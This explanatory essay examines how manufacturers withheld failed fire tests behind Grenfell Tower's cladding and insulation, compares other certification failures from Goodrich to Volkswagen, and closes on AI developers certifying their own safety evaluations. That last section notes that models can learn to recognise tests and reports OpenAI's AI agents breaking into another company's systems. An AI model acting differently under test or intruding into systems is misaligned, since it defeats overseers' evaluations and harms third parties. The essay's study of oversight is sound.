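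## Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation: failed fire tests withheld from outside certifiers

On 14 June 2017, a fire that started in a fourth-floor kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block of flats in west London, spread rapidly over the outside and killed 72 people. The companies that made the tower's cladding and insulation relied on certificates from outside bodies to sell their products, unlike Boeing, where company employees using the regulator's authority did most of the certifying. The Grenfell certificates were wrong, mainly because the makers withheld failed fire tests, but also because the certifiers did not insist on evidence they needed.

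A public inquiry chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) reconstructed the makers' test histories largely from internal emails. Claude Wehrle, a technical manager at the cladding manufacturer Arconic and an important witness, never answered questions about his emails. He declined to give oral evidence, citing a French law that restricts what people may disclose to foreign proceedings, although the French government had said that the law did not appear to apply.

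### What the fire tests measure

European standards grade a product's reaction to fire from A1, the best, down to F. Further codes describe smoke and burning droplets, so B-s2, d0 means Class B with moderate smoke and no burning droplets. To test for Class B, a laboratory mounts at least three specimens as builders would install them, exposes each to a burner and averages the results. A panel that builders can install in two ways can receive two different classes.

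The official guidance for England, Approved Document B, set extra conditions for buildings over 18 metres tall. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products* explains that the outer surface had to reach either European Class B or an older British grade called Class 0. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", which plastic foams are not.

Builders could use combustible insulation and still follow the guidance if the whole wall had passed a large-scale test called BS 8414. The laboratory builds a complete wall on a tall rig, lights a fire at the bottom and records the temperatures higher up. A separate document, BR 135, sets the limits for a pass. Part 1 of the test is for walls on masonry and Part 2 is for walls on steel frames. A pass applies only to the combination of materials tested, not to an insulation board by itself, because a different outer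 panel can change how the fire spreads.

### Arconic: one panel, riveted or folded

Arconic's French subsidiary made Reynobond 55 PE, a panel with a 3-millimetre layer of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Other firms cut the panels to size and either riveted them flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, folded them into shallow trays called cassettes, which hung on hidden rails.

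On 2 December 2004 CSTB, the French national testing organisation for construction, tested the panel in its riveted and cassette forms. The riveted form achieved B-s2, d0. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat.

Wehrle said that everyone at Arconic was puzzled by the cassette result and treated it as rogue. They had expected cassettes to do better than riveted panels because fewer of their edges were exposed. A second test could have checked this, but Arconic did not test cassettes again until 2011, and meanwhile it told customers that the panel was Class B however they mounted it. The reasoning was also wrong, because a fabricator has to cut grooves in the aluminium to fold a panel, which exposes more plastic, and the folded edges then trap the plastic as it melts.

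| Test | Riveted | Cassette |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | B-s2, d0 | Stopped early, no class |
| June 2010 | B-s1, d0 | Not tested |
| 2011 | Not tested | Stopped early, then Class E after a small-flame test |
| July 2013 | C-s2, d0 | Stopped early, Class E |
| 2015, with a black core | C | E |

Even the two Class B results look doubtful. Both tests used a 50-millimetre air gap behind the panel, although 20 millimetres was more realistic. In 2016 Wehrle wrote to colleagues that Arconic had obtained Class B by "arranging" the system to pass. Moore-Bick and colleagues could not establish what he meant, but concluded that the 2004 riveted result was unreliable and that Arconic knew it.

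In March 2010 Wehrle told colleagues that cassettes did not meet Class B and that they had to keep this "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!". That July he assured a customer in writing that Arconic had tested the riveted panel because it was the worst case, although he knew the opposite was true. After the 2011 test he noted that Arconic could still sell the cassettes in countries with less restrictive rules. That November he told a Spanish customer the true class, but Spain's rules had already made cassettes unusable there.

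In 2015 Wehrle also urged his own company, Arconic, to switch urgently to the fire-resistant version of the panel, and in January 2016 he wrote that it should stop offering the plastic-cored version for buildings. As early as 2007, a marketing manager had reported a consultant's question about who would be responsible if a building with plastic-cored panels burned and killed 60 to 70 people. The manager suggested working out what it would cost to sell only the fire-resistant version. Arconic spent years trying to bring the price of that version down to that of the plastic-cored one, but failed and kept selling both in Britain.

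### What the BBA asked and what it certified

Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, to sell to the British housing projects it wanted. The application form it completed in February 2007 required all test data from the previous three years. Both December 2004 tests fell within that period, but Arconic listed only tests of its fire-resistant panel. In May the BBA's project manager asked for data on the standard panel. Wehrle sent him the result of the riveted test, calling it "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE". Arconic's contract required it to disclose any test data it had. The inquiry had no doubt that Wehrle deliberately and dishonestly hid the cassette test.

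The BBA could have discovered the gap by asking whether anyone had tested a cassette, since CSTB's report stated that Class B applied only to riveted panels and the BBA's certificate was going to cover cassettes as well. The BBA's project manager, who was not a fire specialist, thought the fixing method was irrelevant because he was assessing the panel as it left the factory, but nobody could carry out the European test on a panel in that state. The BBA asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a fire-testing laboratory, about the back face of the panel. After Arconic sent more information, the BBA told BRE that it no longer needed help, but the information concerned a different product, made of solid aluminium.

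The certificate, dated 14 January 2008, covered both riveted panels and cassettes without distinguishing between them. In it, the BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", although it had seen Class 0 results only for the fire-resistant panel. One of its managers later said the phrase merely reflected the guidance, which accepted either Class 0 or Class B. But the two grades come from different tests, and a panel can't earn one by passing the test for the other. The BBA also took the view that the certificate applied only to the three finishes it named, which included neither of the colours eventually chosen for Grenfell Tower.

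The BBA was supposed to check every three years that the certificate was still correct. It closed its first review in June 2011 and sent the report to Wehrle on 1 July, two days after CSTB told him it had stopped another cassette test early. The second review began in October 2013. The BBA wrote to Arconic at least 12 times to ask for any new information but got no proper answer. In January 2015 it finished the review anyway, using the information Arconic had published. By then the BBA had a backlog, and the review had passed to a newcomer with no training in cladding or fire.

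The BBA could have suspended the certificate, which would probably have got Arconic's attention, but it did not suspend certificates when companies ignored its questions. CSTB's website apparently listed the Class C and Class E results by this time, but the BBA did not consider searching laboratories' websites part of a review, since the customer was obliged to supply such results.

On 3 February 2014 Wehrle told Arconic's sales staff that every form of the panel was now Class E and that earlier classification reports no longer applied. Deborah French, the UK sales representative, read the message. On 23 April she sent the BBA certificate to Harley, Grenfell Tower's cladding contractor, without comment. She said that she had thought only Class 0 mattered in Britain and had not connected the message with the certificate. Moore-Bick and colleagues did not accept that she had missed the connection.

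Seven weeks after the fire, the BBA reissued the certificate and again described the plastic-cored panel as Class B. Wehrle had commented on the draft without correcting this. The BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the inquiry.

### Kingspan: an old test for a new foam

Kingspan's K15 was a foil-faced board of phenolic foam, a combustible plastic. On 31 May 2005, a masonry wall insulated with K15 passed the BS 8414 fire test at BRE's laboratory. The wall's outer layer was a non-combustible cement-based board of a kind that builders would never use for that purpose. Kingspan hoped this board would represent all non-combustible panels, and that BRE would then write a report supporting the use of K15 with any of them.

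BRE never wrote one. Ivor Meredith, who arranged the test for Kingspan, testified that BRE had suggested the idea and then withdrawn it. BRE's Sarah Colwell denied this, but the inquiry found Meredith's account more convincing. By January 2008 at the latest, Meredith had told his managers that BRE insisted approval covered only what it had tested, but Kingspan kept telling customers that the test showed K15 was suitable for buildings over 18 metres.

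By September 2006 Kingspan was also selling a different K15, with changed foam chemistry and small holes in the foil. The foil's manufacturer had warned in 2005 that such holes could let gases from the burning foam escape and catch fire. On 20 December 2007 a steel-framed wall with the new K15 failed BS 8414. In his report, Meredith called the result a "raging inferno" and wrote that the laboratory had stopped the test early because it was itself in danger of catching fire. Three more walls with the new foam failed between April and June 2008.

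Meredith's managers argued that BS 8414 tests a whole wall, so something other than K15 might have caused the failure. According to Meredith, this was also BRE's "official" position, although a member of its staff had told him unofficially that the foam went on burning after the flame source was out. The managers were right about what the test measures, but by the same reasoning Kingspan could not credit K15 with the 2005 pass on which it based its marketing.

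Kingspan also had more direct evidence from small laboratory tests, which Meredith reported in April 2008. The new foam ignited sooner than the old and gave off twice as much heat. That June the technical director, Dr Rochefort, discussed going back to the old foam for a sister company whose walls had failed. He wrote, "We can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test." The inquiry found no sign that anyone seriously considered withdrawing the new foam from other customers. When the sister company asked why the K15 had kept burning, Rochefort, the technical manager Philip Heath and a third Kingspan employee wrote a reply claiming to be surprised. Heath told a colleague, "I'm spinning so much I'm dizzy".

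### Certificates in place of tests

The BBA first certified K15 in October 2008. Kingspan had not told it about the four failures, or that the wall in the 2005 test had contained a foam the company no longer made. The certificate said of that test that "the product meets the criteria" in BR 135, wording that Kingspan had proposed. It also said that K15 was Class 0, a statement Kingspan had supplied from one of its brochures. Neither the BBA nor Kingspan had a test of the current product to support this. Kingspan had been testing the foil alone on a non-combustible backing, which its marketing head later defended as a technical but common-sense reading of the guidance.

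An early BBA draft limited K15 to buildings of up to 18 metres. Kingspan asked the BBA to remove the limit, and the published certificate instead advised anyone planning a taller building to consult the certificate holder. Architects who wanted the BBA's independent opinion were therefore referred to Kingspan. Two months later the BBA proposed adding that the 2005 test covered one specific construction on masonry. Heath told his staff at Kingspan, "Let the file gather dust, guys." The amended certificate seems to have come out in July 2013, more than four years later.

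In May 2009 Kingspan obtained another certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that check building work. LABC certified K15 as a "material of limited combustibility" suitable above 18 metres. The tests named in the certificate could not have shown this, and Kingspan had not given LABC any fire test data. The scheme was meant to spare councils from checking the same product repeatedly, so any council that relied on the certificate would have repeated LABC's mistake.

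Heath then told colleagues to stop fire testing K15. He wrote that Kingspan would rely on the LABC certificate instead "until we are challenged", although the certificate itself should have depended on test evidence.

The challenges came from outside the certification system. Wintech, a façade consultancy, had been asking since 2006 whether a test on masonry applied to steel-framed buildings. NHBC, the largest private company approving building work, began pressing for evidence in late 2013. It gave Kingspan until 30 June 2014 to produce test results but did not act when the deadline passed.

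Kingspan resumed testing in January 2014. Its first wall failed, as did a second in March with a modified foam. On 7 July a wall with another experimental foam passed. There was evidence that Meredith had made sure the "trial" labels were removed from the boards before they went to BRE, whose report called the material simply K15. Kingspan used this result to sell its standard product until October 2020.

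### Celotex: boards that the report left out

Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, could not work out how Kingspan had produced a plastic foam that seemed acceptable on tall buildings. It decided to make a competing foam, RS5000. In early 2014, the first wall it tested to BS 8414 failed. The second passed in May, but only after Celotex had added fire-resisting boards at critical points. BRE's test report and Celotex's marketing both omitted the boards.

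The inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit in this test. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* quotes the inquiry's finding that Celotex had "embarked on a dishonest scheme" to mislead its customers and the market. LABC also certified RS5000. Even an honest pass would not have applied to Grenfell Tower, because Celotex tested a wall with cement-based outer panels, while the tower's panels were filled with polyethylene.

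### Paid by the maker, and informed by the maker

All three outside bodies earned money from manufacturers. The BBA lowered its price while negotiating with Arconic and let clients decide what it would assess unless it had good reason to object. LABC intended its scheme to bring in long-term business. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* reports the inquiry's view that privatising BRE in 1997 exposed it to "unscrupulous product manufacturers". Experiments with paid auditors suggest that this kind of financial dependence makes checkers more lenient.

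Moore-Bick and colleagues thought that the BBA and LABC had both compromised their independence by negotiating the wording of their certificates with Kingspan, but attributed their part in the deception to "serious incompetence". Between its first assessment of Arconic's panel and the fire, the BBA employed nobody with expertise in how materials react to fire. Even a certifier with no financial interest could have made most of the same mistakes if it had lacked a fire specialist and accepted the manufacturer's text. BRE's conduct is harder to excuse because it did have the expertise.

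Relying on the manufacturer's documents was probably the greater weakness. The BBA's contracts required companies to hand over their test data and report anything new, but the BBA had no routine way to check whether they had. Its factory inspections covered how a product was made but not its fire test results, so a company could pass every inspection while withholding its worst result.

### How much the dishonesty contributed to the fire

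The companies' dishonesty was not proportional to their products' role in the fire. The inquiry's first report, in 2019, found that Arconic's type of panel was the principal reason the flames spread so fast, and that the insulation behind it contributed. Global Insulation's *Final report on Grenfell Tower fire released* quotes the later description of the cladding as "by far the largest contributor". The inquiry accused Kingspan of "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty", but K15 made up only about 5 per cent of the tower's insulation, and Kingspan did not know until after the fire that it was there. Kingspan's influence was mainly indirect, since it had created the market that Celotex wanted to enter.

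It is also uncertain whether an honest certificate would have kept Arconic's panels off the tower. Harley would have learned from it that the cassettes had failed to reach Class B. But the guidance accepted Class 0 as an alternative, and an earlier Arconic panel, also polyethylene between aluminium sheets, had achieved Class 0 in 1997. The inquiry thought Reynobond 55 PE had little chance of doing the same, and noted that its core and coatings were different. If it had passed, though, the guidance would have seemed to allow a panel that performed disastrously in the European test, a flaw that better disclosure would not have corrected.

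*Building* reported that Claude Schmidt, president of Arconic's French subsidiary, denied "deliberate concealment" and said that the BBA "could have found out" about the cassette test in an audit. Yet when the inquiry asked him about the emails of March 2010, he agreed that the company had been concealing the truth from the market. Arconic also argued that designers were responsible for choosing suitable materials, and that the certificate described only what the panel was capable of. Neither argument explains why it broke a contract that required it to disclose its tests. Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* (2024) reproduces the statement Arconic made on the day of the final report, in which it acknowledged its role as one of the suppliers and said it respected the inquiry, but still denied having misled anyone.

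Kingspan admitted serious past failings in its UK insulation business, but stressed that the inquiry had not found that they caused the fire. Celotex said later independent tests had shown that the wall described in its marketing was safe enough to pass. If so, Celotex may not have needed the extra boards, but in 2014 it had no test result showing this, and its customers did not know the boards had been there.

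### Reform and the criminal investigation

In September 2018 the government announced a ban on combustible cladding on new residential buildings above 18 metres. The ban removed the choice between cladding grades that Arconic had exploited, but only for those buildings. In 2024 the inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator certify products, that manufacturers give it each product's full test history, and that certificates include all the test results that supported them.

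The government accepted the aim in February 2025, but objected that a regulator that both issued certificates and policed the system would have a conflict of interest. In a consultation paper that month, it proposed keeping separate certifiers under stricter supervision and placing a general safety duty on manufacturers.

A duty to hand over the full test history would cover the tests the BBA never saw, including the 2004 cassette test and the four failed K15 walls. But Arconic and Kingspan already had a contractual duty to disclose and ignored it for years, so the effect of a new duty would depend largely on whether the new regulator can detect missing tests and punish the manufacturers that withhold them.

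On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations. LBC's *More than 50 people and 20 firms could face charges, including manslaughter* lists corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office among the possible offences. The organisations include the housing ministry, which is immune from prosecution, and the local council, which is not (The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell*). Prosecutors had not charged anyone when the police sent the files (UKNIP's *Grenfell investigation*), and they have promised decisions before 14 June 2027, the tenth anniversary of the fire. Prosecutors cannot use witnesses' evidence to the inquiry against those witnesses, because the Attorney General promised this in return for their testimony. Any case against Meredith or Schmidt would therefore need other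 evidence, such as the companies' emails.

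## What the engineering cases have in common and where they differ

Half a century before the Grenfell inquiry, the American company B.F. Goodrich faced an accusation much like the ones against Arconic and Kingspan. Its lightweight brake design, with only four rotating discs, won an order in June 1967 for 202 brakes for the A-7D, a new US Air Force attack aircraft. The prototypes kept failing their temperature tests. In June 1968 Goodrich nevertheless issued a report that the brake had qualified. Flight tests began a week later, and the brake failed.

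The table compares Goodrich with the five later cases. It omits the Genoa bridge because the judges have not yet published their reasons, so it is still unclear who knew what.

| Case | Contrary measurement | How it lost its force | Who signed | Who outside could see the raw data | Did investigators find deceit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodrich brake, 1968 | Prototypes failed temperature tests | Staff allegedly cooled the brake with fans and miscalibrated the tests | Goodrich issued the report | Nobody, until the Air Force demanded it | An employee alleged it and a colleague partly backed him |
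| Hubble mirror, 1981 | Two instruments showed an error of about 0.4 wave | Engineers blamed the instruments | Perkin-Elmer, without its quality staff | NASA, which assessed some of the photographs | No falsified data; whether the company withheld readings is disputed |
| Challenger joints, 1977–86 | Joints opened under pressure and hot gas eroded the seals | Managers judged each level of damage tolerable | Thiokol, then NASA's Marshall centre | Marshall, the customer | No falsified data, but Marshall kept problems to itself |
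| Macondo well, 2010 | 1,400 psi on a gauge that should have read zero | The crew blamed the "bladder effect" and tested through another pipe | BP's well site leaders, with Transocean's crew | Nobody independent; a BP engineer ashore had the well's data on screen | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2012–17 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | Boeing kept its four-second assumption | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, then the FAA | Apparently nobody at the FAA | Boeing admitted deceit over pilot training, not over this test |
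| Grenfell cladding and insulation, 2004–14 | Panels and walls failed fire tests | The makers withheld the failures | The BBA and LABC | The laboratories, but not the certifiers | Yes |

In every case somebody inside the organisation had the bad result before the product went into service or, with Challenger, before the fatal flight. Giving an outsider access to the raw data did not guarantee that the failure would be prevented. In the Challenger case, Marshall could inspect the damaged seals itself, and some of its engineers thought worse of the joint than Thiokol did, but Marshall also wanted to fly. The laboratories that tested the Grenfell products had the raw data too, but did not issue the certificates.

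### How the contrary measurements lost their force

Only the Goodrich case is mainly about altering the record. The Online Ethics Center's teaching case *B. F. Goodrich Air Force A7D Brake Problem Case* (1995) describes the tests. On the thirteenth attempt, in April 1968, staff nursed the brake through 50 simulated stops with fans blowing on it. Kermit Vandivier, a technical writer, noticed irregularities in the test logs and learned that the engineer Searle Lawson had instructions to miscalibrate the tests. Before the fourteenth attempt, Lawson's superiors told him to qualify the brake "no matter what". Vandivier objected to writing a false report, but wrote it when ordered to.

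At a meeting that July, after the flight tests, Goodrich staff listed 43 discrepancies. The project manager thought three were worth mentioning to LTV, which was building the aircraft. According to Vandivier, the manager called this engineering "rationalization", not lying. In October Goodrich withdrew the report and promised a five-rotor brake at no extra cost.

Most of this chronology comes from Vandivier, and Lawson corroborated only part of it. John Fielder, who reassessed the case in his 1988 article *Give Goodrich a Break*, points out that the only independent evidence in print is the transcript of a four-hour congressional hearing. The brake clearly failed, but it is less certain who gave which orders.

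At Perkin-Elmer and on the Deepwater Horizon, people recorded the bad reading correctly but distrusted the instrument. Each group accepted a fault that seemed to shift the reading in the right direction, but there is no sign that either checked whether the fault was large enough to account for it.

NASA and Thiokol instead changed the criterion from no erosion of the O-rings to erosion within the range they had already seen. They based the new limit on the same flights they were supposed to judge by it, so those flights were almost bound to meet it.

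Boeing kept an assumption that a simulator result had contradicted, which is probably the hardest of these failures to see from outside. A reviewer who checked the safety analysis would have found the accepted four-second figure, and would have needed the separate document with the simulator result to know that anything was wrong.

Arconic deceived the BBA by sending it a genuine test report while withholding the cassette test. A forensic examination of the report would not have revealed the omission. Celotex was similarly selective about a single test when it did not disclose the fire-resisting boards used in it.

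These mechanisms often occur together. The Macondo crew distrusted one gauge, then retested through another pipe and counted the better result. Retesting is harmless if everyone can see all the results, but it can make almost anything pass if only the favourable ones are disclosed.

### What a pass on the fourteenth attempt is worth

An unfit item with a 20 per cent chance of passing a single test has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96 per cent, of passing at least once in fourteen independent attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for the footbridge cable. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Goodrich, whose brake never properly passed and whose test conditions changed between attempts.

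How much a pass should persuade a customer depends on how many attempts the maker had. Suppose a fit item passes 95 per cent of the time and an unfit one 20 per cent, and the customer initially thinks the item is equally likely to be either. If it passes on its only attempt, the probability that it is fit rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent. If the maker had up to fourteen attempts and reports only that the item passed, the probability is about 51 per cent. The customer has learned almost nothing, because nearly every item, fit or not, would pass at least once in fourteen attempts. If the maker instead discloses thirteen failures followed by a pass, the customer can be practically certain that the item is unfit.

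Real tests are seldom independent. A brake that always overheats, for example, will fail all fourteen tests. Repeating a test helps the maker most when results vary by chance, because the specimens differ or the laboratory cannot hold conditions steady.

A maker may also have improved the item between attempts, which is what development testing is for. The earlier failures are then weaker evidence about the final version. But the pass applies only to that version, so that is the version customers must receive. Kingspan passed a fire test with an experimental foam and used the result to sell its standard foam.

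A pass is meaningful only if the report includes the number of attempts and the result of each, the pass criterion and the date it was set, the exact version tested, and any changes between attempts. If the maker discarded a result, the report should give the cause. It should also describe any help the item had during the test that it would lack in service, such as Goodrich's fans.

### Three explanations, and where each fails

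One common explanation is that managers weigh the money or time they will save against the chance of harm or exposure, and decide to take the risk. This fits the Grenfell manufacturers best, since their emails show them keeping bad results from people who would have acted on them.

This explanation fits Goodrich less well. The order was worth only $69,417, and everyone knew that flight tests were due in the last weeks of June 1968, so a false report could hide a bad brake for only a few days. Perhaps the managers were making a desperate attempt to gain time for a better design, and by September Goodrich was developing the five-rotor brake. At Macondo the explanation fails almost completely, because the men who passed the well were on the rig above it.

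Drift, which Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, explains why NASA and Thiokol kept flying with damaged seals, but it fits the other cases less well. It requires a series of departures, each making the next slightly easier to accept. The Macondo test took about three hours, which left little time for such a series. Two of the crew claimed to have seen the bladder effect before, so the industry may have drifted, but the only evidence is what others remembered them saying. Boeing started with four seconds and kept that figure, with no later departures. At Arconic, Claude Wehrle told his colleagues to keep the cassette result "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!", so he clearly did not regard it as normal.

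A third explanation, that the information never reached the people who needed it, fits only some of the cases. Perkin-Elmer's optical division kept its conflicting readings behind a locked door, and Boeing's chief project engineer said he approved a stronger MCAS without knowing about the simulator result. But the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' objections at length and overruled them, and at Macondo everyone who needed the information could look at the same gauge.

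None of these explanations accounts for Macondo. A better one is that the crew and the well site leaders did not understand the test well enough, and nobody had given them a written criterion. The BBA's part in the Grenfell case was similar, since it assessed a fire risk without a fire specialist. Writers on organisational failure say less about ignorance than about greed or culture, probably because ignorance is less interesting to write about.

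### The overrides that nobody hears about

These six cases are well known because the product failed. Suppose organisations override 1,000 contrary measurements and are right 950 times, because the instrument was faulty or the objection was mistaken. If one in ten of the 50 wrong overrides leads to a disaster, investigators will study only those five, and readers may conclude that people should never override a contrary measurement. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because people rarely investigate products that don't fail.

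Hindsight also makes these cases harder to judge. After an accident, investigators know which reading mattered and can search the files for it. Before the accident, it was one of many readings, some of which looked just as alarming and meant nothing. A fairer test is whether anyone raised the right doubt at the time. Perkin-Elmer's audit team did, as did Thiokol's engineers. At Macondo, the only recorded doubts were Lee Lambert's question and Vidrine's unease, neither of which amounted to an objection.

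Cases that came to light without an accident avoid part of the problem. In 2011 an anonymous employee alleged that Carmel Forge, an Israeli maker of jet engine parts, had altered test data over 15 years. Pratt & Whitney, an engine manufacturer in the same group, confirmed that staff had doctored test results for the metal so that some parts appeared to meet strict standards when they did not. Associated Press' *Pratt & Whitney discloses fraudulent engine tests* (2013) reports that the FAA found no evidence of non-conforming parts. That is hard to reconcile with Pratt & Whitney's statement, but both organisations agreed that the parts were performing normally, and no parts were recalled.

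#### Daihatsu and Toyota

Japan's car scandals offer a much larger sample, because the government had the cars checked again. In 2023 Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota, admitted submitting a crash result from a car's passenger side as if it came from the driver's side. An outside committee then found 174 further irregularities across 25 categories of test. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that they affected 64 models and three engines, including cars sold abroad. In some crash tests, staff had set airbags to fire on a timer instead of when the car's sensor detected the collision.

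Daihatsu told Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) about 142 irregularities in 46 models. It had checked them itself and reported a possible breach of the safety standards in only one (MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023)). The possible breach concerned whether a small car's doors would unlock after a side collision. Inspectors then visited the company and found 14 more irregularities (MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024)).

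The ministry checked whether each affected product met the standards, except for one model still in development. Of 45 models, 42 complied, as did all four engines. The other three did not meet the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear collision (MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024)). They were the same truck, which Daihatsu, Toyota and Mazda sold under different names.

About 93 per cent of the models were acceptable even though their certification was not. Employees had told themselves that cutting corners did not affect safety, and they were mostly right. The truck shows why that was not a safe assumption. Daihatsu's own check had flagged a different vehicle. Daihatsu's *Regarding the publication of the verification results of standard conformity* explains that a fixture could come loose and fail to hold the truck's battery, and calls this a "separate issue from the irregularities".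 That may well be true, but one purpose of a crash test is to find faults that nobody suspected. The ministry had already revoked the truck's approval because Daihatsu had tested altered vehicles.

The ministry also told 85 other companies to look for misconduct in their own applications. Five reported misconduct, including Toyota, which named seven affected models and said on 5 July 2024 that it had found no more. Inspectors found another seven. The seven models Toyota had reported met the standards, as did one of the seven that inspectors found. The ministry referred the other six to the foreign authorities that had approved them (MLIT's *トヨタ自動車（株）の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024)). Mazda reported that its five affected models also met the standards.

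Toyota's search was incomplete, and inspectors had to visit the company to discover what it had missed. This makes the 80 clean reports less reassuring, because a company that investigates itself and reports finding nothing is certifying itself again.

The cases Toyota published in July 2024 range from serious to almost petty. In one pedestrian test, staff rounded down the collision speed to keep it within the limits. In another, they reused a bumper from an earlier test. In a steering test, they used a different steering wheel from the one they had declared, but submitted photographs of the declared one.

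Many of the employees in the Japanese cases had no failing result to override. They had skipped a valid test or done it under the wrong conditions, often on a car that would have passed, so the retests do not prove that most overrides are right. In one case, staff did have a bad result. A Lexus RX engine produced too little power in a 2015 test, and they adjusted its control system. The ministry later found that the model complied, so the employees had dishonestly set aside the result but still reached a correct conclusion about the car.

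Another affiliate, Toyota Industries, had rewritten engine control software, changed parts during endurance tests and substituted emissions results. Three of the five industrial engines involved failed to meet the legal standards. Five engines are too few to give a reliable rate, and the failures concerned exhaust emissions rather than crash safety. Still, the proportion of failing products was much higher than at Daihatsu, so the 93 per cent figure should not be applied to other companies.

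MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024) found no case of managers ordering the misconduct. It blamed rigid schedules, managers who left certification to junior staff, and workplaces where problems were hard to report. These causes combine drift with blocked communication, though managers had set the schedules and the schedules served a commercial purpose. Daihatsu's investigators gave a similar account. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* quotes their chairman, Makoto Kaiami, describing the prevailing attitude as "No failure can be forgiven". The investigators also concluded that nobody would have detected a deception.

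### Volkswagen's genuine laboratory results

Daihatsu sometimes altered the car it sent for testing, whereas Volkswagen programmed cars to run differently during a test. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

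This does not fit any of the mechanisms in the six cases, because the deception was in the product. The laboratory did not have to falsify a reading or distrust an instrument, and nobody changed the criterion. An auditor with every number from the official test would have found that the car really had passed.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing diesel cars in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on American roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted about 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another about 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit, which made it hard to argue that the method was at fault or that no diesel could comply on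 the road.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. This familiar tactic of questioning the measurement held off the regulators for more than a year. In December 2014 the company began a recall to fix the problem, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found only a small improvement. The American authorities then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the software existed. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

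## How AI developers certify their own safety evaluations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, run safety evaluations on their own models, judge the results and decide whether to release the models, under policies they wrote and can rewrite. Good results are harder to trust because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

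The policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025). OpenAI's is out of date in places. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes steps the company has added since the breach.

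### From threshold to release

To evaluate a model's safety, a developer first needs a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown software flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a model had reached that level for the first time. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no separate entry for cybersecurity.

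Next, evaluators set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, or because it had poor instructions, had no suitable tools or refused to try. Evaluators therefore have to draw out its full ability, which they call elicitation. Careless elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, which is the result the developer would prefer.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set numerical requirements for safety evaluations, including a share of computing power to spend on elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer in the scale of the model. In October 2024 the company replaced them with general requirements because it thought nobody could yet calculate such a buffer with confidence. It also disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.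 It judged that the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low.

If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, block them with a separate filter, restrict access or monitor use. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. It now requires a safety review before employees can use a model for practical work, and another before public release. The earlier review matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

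The developer then reviews the results internally and decides whether to release the model. It usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and its test results, alongside the release.

### Who signs

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Internal experts, who draft a risk report and gather criticism from staff | Internal teams, who write a safety case |
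| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body within Google |
| Who can override | The board, whose safety committee oversees decisions | The board and a trust must approve some decisions | Not specified |
| What the developer records or publishes | Evaluation results for major releases | A system card for each release, and a redacted risk report every three to six months | Model cards; it also aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

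None of the three normally needs a regulator's or outside certifier's agreement before a release. Boeing's representatives at least acted for the FAA.

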